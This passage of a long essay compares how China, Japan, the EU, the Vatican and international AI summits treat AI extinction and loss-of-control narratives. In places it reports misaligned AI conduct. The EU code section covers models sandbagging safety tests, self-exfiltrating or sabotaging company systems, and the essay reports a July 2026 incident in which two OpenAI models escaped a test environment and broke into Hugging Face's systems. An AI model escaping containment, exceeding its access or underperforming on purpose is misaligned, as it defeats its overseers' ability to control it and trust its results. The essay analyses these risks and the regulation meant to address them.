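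The most serious problem is that Beijing cannot cut the power to data centres abroad, whether they run Chinese or American models. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems run in many data centres around the world, with backups, so they cannot be shut down from one place. Chinese companies also release models that anyone can download. According to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, Chinese models handled more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, an American platform that gives customers access to many models.

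Some American politicians also put faith in an off switch. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, and members of both parties in Congress had proposed a law to require one. Chinese officials would face fewer legal obstacles to using such a switch but the same technical problems.

### What Chinese leaders may believe

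Chinese leaders may not believe that humans could lose control of AI. This would explain why their binding rules deal mostly with political content, why the association has no power over companies, and why Chen left loss of control out of his list. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the New York Times that people in the industry often ignore such discussions because they think AI is still at a very early stage.

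The view that Chinese leaders don't believe AI could escape human control doesn't explain Xi's July speech very well, because he could have promoted international cooperation by talking only about fraud and cyberattacks, as many leaders do. Nor does it explain why Framework 2.0, a technical document mainly for Chinese officials and companies, recommends emergency controls for extreme situations. Someone who holds this view could reply that such recommendations commit the government to very little. That reply would be much less convincing if the government made tests for loss of control compulsory.

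Another possibility is that officials believe in the danger but think the state can always stop it. Zhang's stop button and the framework's one-click control both fit this view, which explains how officials can discuss loss of control without sounding frightened. But people also recommend such controls because they worry that they don't have any, so the framework may instead reflect a fear that China lacks a way to shut AI down.

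This reading doesn't easily explain the foreign ministry's statement that no country can solve the problem alone, or Xi's request for a global system. A leader who was sure he could shut AI down would have less need for other countries' help, unless he was worried about AI in places he could not reach. The reading also doesn't explain Yi Zeng's warning that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, but he was speaking as a scientist, and the government may not share his view.

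On the third reading, Chinese leaders see the warnings as a device to hold China back. The Global Times editorial is the clearest evidence, and Chen's complaint about countries that invoke national security is similar. In July, Science and Technology Daily had already accused the United States of using "safety" as an excuse to keep its best models for itself. Its main example was an American order in June that temporarily barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

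Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious when Americans talk about making AI safe. Amodei openly wanted to keep China behind, and some Americans have discussed much harsher methods. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* criticized a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which considered military strikes to stop China from being the first to build human-level AI. The report's lead author conceded that such strikes could lead to military escalation.

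But a plot to hold China back would need the American government's cooperation, and Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The suspicion also doesn't explain the Chinese warnings that came before Amodei's essay, from Zhang's wild horse remark in 2023 to Xi's speech, since Chinese officials had no reason to invent a danger just to weaken their own country. It is more reasonable to suspect the export controls, which Washington does enforce.

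The second and third readings are compatible, and together they fit the official statements best. A government can believe that AI might escape control, trust itself to prevent this at home, and be suspicious of Americans who want to manage the problem by restricting China. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst quoted by Business Standard, saw a similar fear on both sides, with each country trying to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

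## Japan: friendly robots and the limits of that explanation

Writers often explain Japan's attitude to AI by its religions, much as some explain China's calm about superintelligence by its philosophy. Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, made the usual case in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He wrote that the Japanese are "kind of looking forward to" their robot overlords. The argument has five steps:

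1. Shinto and Buddhism allow objects, including machines, to have a spirit or to be sacred.
2. People who grow up with this idea find it natural to accept a robot as a companion.
3. Fiction strengthened the habit. Osamu Tezuka's comic-book robot Astro Boy protects people, while Americans grew up with the Terminator.
4. The Japanese therefore like robots more than Westerners do.
5. So they don't fear that AI will take over.

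### Spirits in machines

Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) gives a more scholarly version, based on a comparison of the United States and Japan that he first published in 2006. He argues that American writers on AI took from Judaism and Christianity the hope of leaving the body behind, while Japanese religion allows the robot itself to be sacred. In Shinto, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured things. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. When factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers.

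The anthropologist Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, doubts the first step of this explanation. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and he traces the popular picture of a gentle religion in which everything is alive largely to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He also found a contradiction in Geraci's 2006 paper. The paper reported that factories dropped the rituals once robots became common, but an ancient belief about all objects shouldn't fade when the objects stop being new.

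Gygi tells the story of a priest called Eikan, who was walking around an altar in 1082 when the statue of the Buddha Amida came down and joined him. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and Amida looked back and told him he was slow. Nobody would have considered this a miracle if people had expected statues to be alive.

Memorial services for Sony's robot dog Aibo look like better evidence, but they also supplied spare parts. In 2018 the priest Bungen Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra for 109 of the dogs at a rural temple. White and Katsuno explain in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* that the services came about because Sony had stopped repairing the dogs and a former employee's repair company needed parts. The company's staff outnumbered the owners at the services, and after each one they packed up the dogs to be "organ donors" for repairs.

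Many owners felt real attachment to their Aibo robot dogs, but Sony had worked hard to produce it. Its engineers designed Aibo to learn from its owner and occasionally to say "nasty things" back. A consultant who owned companion robots told White and Katsuno that he believed his possessions had spirits because he wanted to believe it. White and Katsuno conclude that designers and owners cultivate the sense that a robot is alive, rather than simply inheriting it from antiquity.

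In the prayer he wrote for the service, Ōi recalled dynamite and radium and warned that humanity would fall into crisis if people steered technology in the wrong direction. He evidently saw no conflict between honouring a robot dog and warning about technology.

White and Katsuno (2022) explain in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* that Japan's emotional robots are less purely Japanese than they look. A Japanese project was planning robots with emotions by 1985, ten years before the American computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed something similar. But Aibo and SoftBank's humanoid Pepper both draw on the American psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that faces show the same six basic emotions everywhere. Even *kansei*, the word some engineers use for a uniquely Japanese sensitivity to objects, began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*.

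### Robots for an ageing country

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson accepts the Shinto explanation, but her book on Japanese robots also offers a political one. In 2007 the government published Innovation 25, a plan for a society full of robots by 2025. Japan's population was ageing and its birth rate was low. Robots could help look after old people and do housework, which would support the traditional family and reduce the need for immigrants.

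Robertson told White in an interview that robots are so expensive to develop that they mirror the values of the state and the companies that pay for them. She added that most roboticists are men who assume that women run the home and men earn the money, and that they design male and female robots accordingly. In a review of her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Borthwick (2020) objects that finding the government's ideology in its own texts is unsurprising. He also thinks she makes Japanese politics look too top-down.

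Later events support Robertson's warning about hype more than the idea of a robot-loving nation. She pointed out that most consumer robots were one-off prototypes and that publicity videos were often heavily edited and sped up. In *Global AI Ethics*, a review of research on several countries, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) reported that most Japanese families were unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives. By October 2024, Japan had about 2.3 million foreign workers, while humanoid helpers were still rare in Japanese homes.

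### Astro Boy and the Puppet Master

Ito quotes Tezuka as saying that robots meet "simply quiet acceptance" in Japan. Tezuka's comics are less peaceful. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. In *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being leads robots in a revolt against humans.

Mamoru Oshii's film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) comes closer to the fear of losing control. The Puppet Master, a program that a government ministry created for espionage, becomes conscious and escapes. It hacks into people's brains and leaves a rubbish collector with memories of a wife and daughter who never existed. It then asks to merge with Motoko Kusanagi, the cyborg officer who has been hunting it, and she agrees. Their merger is a little like the union of human and machine in Kurzweil's Singularity.

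Ito's own example is the animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, which he remembers for its "cyborg ecstasy". In its concluding film, nearly everyone on Earth dissolves into a single being. So Japanese audiences are familiar with apocalyptic stories. The difference may be in who causes the apocalypse, since Japanese stories often set a good robot against an evil human or against other robots.

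### What people told researchers

Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, tested whether the Japanese really like robots more. They gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online groups for Aibo fans. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a lower score means a more positive attitude.

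| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. The Japanese came third on both and last on emotions, where only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and only barely. Bartneck and his co-authors conclude that the Japanese worry about robots' effect on society. That seems too strong, since four of the other six countries scored worse on that question.

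The Chinese result fits poorly with the religious explanation. Buddhism and Confucianism shaped both China and Japan, yet Chinese participants were significantly less positive about interacting with robots than Japanese, British or American participants.

The sample was far from representative. It included only 21 Mexicans, and Aibo fans, who were more positive than other people, made up 63% of the Americans but 38% of the Germans. The study gives reason to doubt the stereotype, but it can't be used to rank countries.

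Later research hasn't settled the matter. In two experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants, the Japanese reported more positive attitudes to robots, but a test of automatic associations found no such difference. When other researchers compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. Japanese people may be more willing to say they like robots, even if their immediate reactions are no warmer.

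Even if Japanese respondents were clearly more positive about robots, that would not show that they fear superintelligence less. The questionnaire covered topics such as talking to robots and robots' influence on children. Someone who loves a robot dog could still fear a superintelligence, which would not need a body.

### The charge of techno-orientalism

*Orientalism* is Edward Said's term for the Western habit of describing Asia as the West's exotic opposite. In 1995 the British scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins applied the idea to technology. *Techno-orientalism* is the portrayal of Japan, and now often China, as a futuristic place whose people are strangely comfortable with machines. It lets Western writers admire or fear the Japanese without treating them as ordinary people who disagree with each other.

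The friendly-robot argument fits this description well, though Japanese people also promote it. Gygi connects it with the government's attempt to brand the country as a "robot kingdom". Some Japanese academics left *kansei* untranslated in English, and colleagues worried that this was "self-Orientalising". Roboticists in Japan regularly tell visiting anthropologists that animism explains the country's interest in robots.

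The charge explains why the argument is popular, but it can't show that the argument is false, because a flattering stereotype might still be accurate. The abandoned factory rituals, the reluctant families and the questionnaire scores are stronger reasons for doubt.

### The "2045 problem"

The idea of the singularity also reached the Japanese public directly. In 2012 Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University published a popular book called *The 2045 Problem*, named after the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity. On 29 September 2015 more than 600 people attended a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo, which the economy ministry co-hosted, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in Dentsu-ho, an advertising company's magazine.

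Matsuda predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Dentsu-ho reported that he also said people would probably become immortal by then. He warned that countries that missed the Singularity would become developing nations, and said Japan was investing only a hundredth as much in research as the United States. "If this continues, Japan's defeat is certain," he said. Matsuda adapted Kurzweil's story by adding a national threat, in which the world divides into winning and losing countries.

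The fearful version of the story also reached Japan under the name "singularity". *SINGULARITYと法* (羽田野 2016), an article on the singularity and the law, opens with the theory that in about 2045 AI will surpass people, become conscious and escape their control. It attributes this theory to both Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking, although Kurzweil mainly expected people to merge with machines. It defines the "2045 problem" as the question of what would happen then and whether humanity could cope. A Japanese reader could therefore fear 2045 even though the date comes from Kurzweil, who was optimistic about the singularity.

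Researchers still argue with Kurzweil. Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), writing in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, complain that he considered faster chips but not the programs that run on them. They think AI systems are improving even faster than exponentially.

Toru Nishigaki, an information scientist, rejected the whole idea in his 2018 book *AI Genron*. According to Yamamoto's summary in *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, he argued that machines can't have minds of their own because their rules ultimately come from outside, while a living thing changes its own rules in ways that no outsider can fully predict. Nishigaki also thought that AI sorts things by appearance and misses human concepts, such as the distinction between farmed and wild yellowtail, which Japanese supermarkets sell under different names. Language models now handle such distinctions easily, and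 a machine wouldn't need a mind of its own to be dangerous.

Nishigaki is the clearest Japanese example of resistance to the singularity narrative. He traces the idea to Judaism and Christianity, with their creator God and chosen people. Part of his evidence is that many leading computer scientists, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, have Jewish roots, but a person's ancestry doesn't show where their ideas come from. His argument is also techno-orientalism in reverse, since it treats belief in the singularity as peculiar to the West. He is more persuasive on politics, where he warns that a rich few will present AI's output as an oracle and avoid responsibility for what it does.

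### Masayoshi Son's superintelligence

The most influential Japanese believer in the singularity is Masayoshi Son, founder of the technology investor SoftBank. According to Dentsu-ho, the idea strongly influenced the thirty-year vision SoftBank published in 2010. In 2017 Son predicted that a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. In June 2024 he told shareholders that an artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people could arrive in about ten years, and that he had been born to bring it about.

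Son's story is best classed as adoption. Like American companies, he has moved the date forward, expects the machines to benefit humanity, and wants his own company to help build them. He studied in California, and SoftBank has become one of OpenAI's largest investors. His vision therefore has far more money behind it than Matsuda's ever had, though much of that money goes to the United States.

SoftBank also made Pepper, which it launched in 2014 as a robot that could read emotions. It stopped production in 2020, after making about 27,000, because demand was weak.

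### Researchers and officials

Hiroshi Yamakawa wants to build human-level AI and worries about the consequences. After attending a conference on the subject in Oxford in 2012, he co-founded a Japanese group that models AI on the structure of the brain. He argued at the Tokyo summit that an open community should develop human-level AI, because AI specialists alone couldn't foresee its effects on society.

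In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), Yamakawa warned that a few people with destructive technology could endanger everyone, and suggested that a network of AI systems might keep the peace. In this version of the extinction story, humans are the main danger and AI is a possible safeguard. The plan works only if the systems keep the goals people intended, and Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to ensure this before building a superintelligence.

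Official policy mostly encourages AI. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms. The cabinet's first plan under the act, approved that December, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute advises developers to evaluate ten things, including toxic output, fairness and security. Loss of control is not a separate item, but its absence doesn't show that Japan resists apocalypse narratives.

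Japan has addressed the danger more directly abroad. In 2023, while Japan chaired the G7, the group of rich democracies agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, companies should consider the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. This is an adaptation of the apocalypse narrative, because the code accepts that AI may escape control but leaves out extinction and any date, and is voluntary. At home, the 2025 act lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but not fine a company that ignores the advice.

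## Europe: extinction warnings in EU law and in Catholic teaching

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning from the *Statement on AI Risk* in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* on 13 September. The Commission proposes and helps enforce EU law. According to ANSA (2023), she also proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The *Statement on AI Risk* had not said who should act, and she wanted Europe to take the lead. A month later, she was among the leaders who endorsed the Hiroshima code.

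In the same speech, she called the EU's planned AI Act "the world's first comprehensive pro-innovation AI law", Mangin reported for the news service Agence Europe. That description suggests the act was not meant chiefly to prevent extinction. The Commission had proposed it in 2021 mainly to make AI products safe and protect people's rights.

### From extinction to "systemic risk"

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use, so software that ranks job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. It had no rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023, and the act became law in 2024. ChatGPT had already given them a good reason to act before von der Leyen's speech, though the speech may have helped.

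The act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The risk must come from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through the many businesses that use the model. Human extinction would count as a significant market impact, although few people would describe it in economic terms. The wording probably reflects the EU's legal powers more than its leaders' fears, because the EU based the act largely on its right to regulate the common market.

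*Recital 110*, an introductory passage in the EU's AI Act, lists examples of AI risks, including "unintended issues of control", models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, and help with making weapons. Much of the wording comes from the Hiroshima code. The largest disaster on the list is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Lawmakers didn't mention extinction, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so a lawyer could argue that the act covers it too.

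### What the Code of Practice keeps

The Commission then asked independent experts to turn these general duties into instructions engineers could follow. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that companies must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio had signed the extinction statement, so in this case one of the people who gave the warning also helped write the rules.

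The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include self-improvement, which is Good's mechanism, and power-seeking, which is central to Bostrom's argument. But the definition doesn't require any deaths or a superintelligent model.

| | *Statement on AI Risk*, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 |
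|---|---|---|---|
| What do they expect? | Possible extinction | Many kinds of harm, including problems of control | People may be unable to direct, change or stop a model |
| When? | No date | No date, but the risk grows with a model's abilities and reach | Each company estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk |
| Whom does it threaten or save? | Humanity | Up to a city, a field of activity or a community, among other harms | Public safety, people's rights and society as a whole |
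| Who should act? | Not specified | AI companies, under the Commission's supervision | AI companies, which set their own limits and report them to the Commission |

The extinction statement gave no date, but the code requires a company that defines levels of risk to estimate in writing when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions.

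Other parts of the code treat a hostile machine as a real possibility. Companies must guard against a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. The security rules list the model itself among possible insider threats, because it might copy itself out of the company's computers or sabotage them. Companies must also consider whether a harm would be permanent, which is as close as the code comes to existential risk.

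Before releasing a model, a company identifies the risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company writes its own definition of "acceptable", which is a weakness, although it has to justify that definition to the Commission. It must normally hire outside evaluators, but it can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

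Replacing extinction with loss of control makes the rule much easier to enforce, because an official can check whether a company tested its model for self-copying, but not whether humanity will die out. But the duties have to be proportionate to the risk, and a danger to one city justifies far less expense and delay than a danger to everyone. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, while an intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a laboratory, with an unreleased model. The code requires companies to assess risks during development, but its legal force depends on the act.

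### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, test models and impose fines. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

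Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list, and Meta refused to sign.

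In late August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, estimated that the job would probably take more than 150 and attributed slow recruitment to the EU's pay scales.

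### Does the extinction story distract regulators?

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Commission not to focus all its enforcement on cyberattacks and loss of control. Dagens PS reported that she wanted it to consider the whole range of risks rather than set its priorities by the headlines.

The timing of the rules gives some support to her view. The EU has postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, while the rules that cover loss of control are already in force. But the postponement was part of a package meant to make compliance easier for business, and fear of extinction had no obvious role in it. The same package banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The requests about training data also suggest that the AI Office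 still considers more ordinary problems.

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made a broader attack in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). He argued that believers in the singularity assume that computers will keep getting faster at the same rate and that a faster computer is a more intelligent one. He compared their story to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers believed the material world was badly made and wanted to free the spirit from it. He also compared technology companies that warn about AI to firefighters who start fires. In his view, these warnings draw attention away from the companies' growing power over matters that used to belong to the state.

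Ganascia's doubts about computing power look weaker than they did in 2017, since companies have greatly improved AI by using more computing power. His comparison with Gnosticism has the same limits as other religious comparisons. His strongest argument is political. Companies that frighten governments can end up advising them, and several of the companies that gave the warnings now set their own limits under the European code.

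It is harder to argue that this code favored large firms. The people who drafted the safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. Those are mostly the large firms that Ganascia distrusts, and their smaller competitors are exempt. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that at least one large firm didn't consider the code an advantage.

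People who want stronger rules on loss of control over AI can point to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint doesn't depend on predictions of a singularity, since it concerns a break-in that has already happened and that nobody told the models to carry out.

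*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that governments should prepare for loss of control over AI before a serious case occurs. It grades loss of control by severity and duration, so that a regulator can treat a brief malfunction differently from a permanent takeover. It also recommends limiting what an AI system can access and what it has permission to do. Those limits would be useful even if the developers had misjudged the system's goals.

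According to a briefing by Britain's House of Lords Library, experts disagree about whether and when AI systems will actively undermine human control on a dangerous scale. The incident at Hugging Face shows that developers can fail to contain a model, but not that they couldn't stop it.

### The Vatican on existential risk

The Catholic Church can discuss extinction more directly than the EU because it doesn't have to base its teaching on the common market. Its most detailed treatment of AI under Pope Francis was *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note approved by Francis and written by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

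The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* discusses existential risk in its section on war, immediately after autonomous weapons. It reports that some AI researchers fear for "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself" and says this danger "demands serious attention". The next paragraph calls the misuse of AI by malicious people a more immediate concern.

The Church already had a teaching, developed largely in response to nuclear bombs, about weapons that could destroy whole populations. Vatican officials extended it to AI. This gave the extinction warning a respectable place in Catholic thought, but it also changed the danger it described. In their version the danger starts with a machine built to kill, while Bostrom was at least as worried about a machine given a harmless task.

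A separate passage comes closer to his concern, though it doesn't mention extinction. The officials write that people may become less able to control AI as it learns more independently, and that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have given them. Many AI safety researchers would question the second claim, because developers can't yet reliably give a model the goals they intend.

The Vatican counts as having adapted the extinction warning under the rule used for the other cases. It accepts that machines could threaten humanity, gives no date, and asks families, companies, governments and international bodies to act, each at its own level.

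### Bodies and persons

The Vatican is much less sympathetic to transhumanism. In a footnote, the two dicasteries object that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle. In Catholic teaching a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so a mind copied into a machine would not be a saved person. This is a good answer to Moravec, who wanted to leave the body behind, but a weaker one to Fedorov, who wanted to bring the dead back in their bodies.

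Vatican officials deny that AI can think, and call it "a tool, not a person". Many of the German and American experts whom Richter and colleagues interviewed also insisted that AI is only a tool, but the Vatican draws the moral conclusion that only a human being can be responsible for a decision. In its view, if a bank refuses a loan or an army bombs a house on the advice of software, a person must still answer for it.

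The officials deny that machines have minds but take the danger of extinction seriously, so they apparently think a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything.

Pope Leo XIV gave the subject more authority by devoting his first encyclical, a major letter on Church teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that encyclical, Pope Leo XIII defended the rights of workers during the Industrial Revolution. The date therefore links AI to the history of factories, wages and social reform more than to prophecies about the end of the world.

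In *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries had already written that people should never misrepresent AI as a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage, but the Commission didn't take this up. The dicasteries wanted people to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and they repeated Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. They also asked for regulation that keeps companies and other legal entities accountable for how they use AI.

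### A church with its own end of the world

Catholics already believe that history will end, when Christ returns, raises the dead and judges everyone. The Church and proponents of the singularity therefore make competing promises about death, and a cynic could say that the Vatican is only defending its own doctrine against a rival.

Rivalry with religion partly explains the dicasteries' response to AI. They worry that people will turn to AI for a fulfilment that only God can give, and they call putting an artefact in God's place idolatry. But rivalry doesn't explain why they take extinction seriously, since a secular catastrophe competes with the Last Judgement as much as a secular paradise competes with heaven.

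Older doctrine explains the combination better. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of the Church's beliefs, rejects every claim that people can achieve within history the salvation that God will bring beyond it. The Church has also used this argument against political utopias. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas, the Church's most influential theologian, rejected Joachim of Fiore's prediction of a coming age of the Spirit. If the idea of the singularity descends from Joachim, as some scholars believe, it descends from a hope that Aquinas considered mistaken. Calling the singularity "Christian" therefore explains little about who will believe in it unless the term specifies which Christians.

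The same doctrine doesn't rule out a disaster that people cause themselves. The Vatican officials write about preventing humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction", and they want strict ethical scrutiny of military AI. A believer could trust God never to let a machine wipe out humanity, much as Katir trusts the Hindu gods to prevent a catastrophe, but the officials don't offer that assurance.

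They do cite a verse from the Book of Revelation, the Bible's account of the apocalypse, when they discuss machines that seem to speak. In the verse, a false prophet gives breath to the image of a beast so that it can talk and demand worship. They use it to warn people against worshipping AI and don't base any prediction on it.

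## The AI summits and African priorities

Governments held four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. At the first, in Britain, they warned of catastrophe. The third produced an international statement that did not mention AI's possible danger to humanity's survival. The Vatican signed it, although Vatican officials had written two weeks earlier that this danger demanded serious attention.

| Summit | Wording on the worst risks | Who endorsed the main text |
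|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
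| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a basis for trust and economic benefits | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

### From "safety" to "impact"

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, traced the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. The declaration adapted the American warning by leaving out extinction and giving no date. It made everyone responsible, from governments to universities, with a particularly large share for the companies that build the most powerful systems.

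In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called innovation, inclusivity and safety "inter-related goals" in a joint declaration (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from a larger group described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) lists deception, manipulation, and models that copy themselves without permission. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not among the Seoul signatories. Their absence was not necessarily a protest, since Ireland belongs to the EU, which did sign.

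The Paris statement included none of this detail. The signatories at the AI Action Summit (2025) praised the two earlier meetings for their work on safety, but they promised to keep addressing only one specific danger, the threat to "information integrity". Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy use and inequality between countries.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, Business Standard reported. The text no longer included the catastrophe story, so that can't have been what they were rejecting. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain's objection was partly the opposite. Its government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

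Both signed in New Delhi, along with China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total later rose to 91 countries and organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains only voluntary initiatives, which probably made it easier to sign.

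### Why the theme changed

Each host chose a theme that suited its interests. Britain, home to DeepMind, was setting up the first government institute to test advanced models. President Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France. India wanted to be a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and Modi described AI at its summit as fortune rather than fear. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

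A second explanation, American policy under President Trump, doesn't fit the dates very well. The ministers in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. His government's attitude may better explain why catastrophe did not return to the centre of discussion in New Delhi.

Some people point instead to wider participation, because poorer countries wanted to discuss access to AI. The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. But India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the warnings at both Bletchley and Seoul, so they evidently had no objection in principle to discussing severe risks, though they may have wanted to discuss other things as well.

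Pressure from industry is also plausible. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, observe that governments became interested in safety institutes just as large technology companies were cutting back their safety measures. But companies had little reason to fight a non-binding warning. At Seoul some of them even promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, as Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. The hosts' interests fit the timing best, although only the negotiators' drafts could show who removed which words.

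The warning continued to appear outside the declarations. After Bletchley, a British minister told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in an interim version before Seoul, in full before Paris, and in a second edition before New Delhi. It still covers loss of control, since scientists can warn about a danger in a report like this without first getting 86 governments to agree on the wording.

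### Development first

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven signed in Paris. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines what African governments emphasise when they set the agenda themselves. It covers 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the national AI strategies of 13 countries. It grades each country's documents for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

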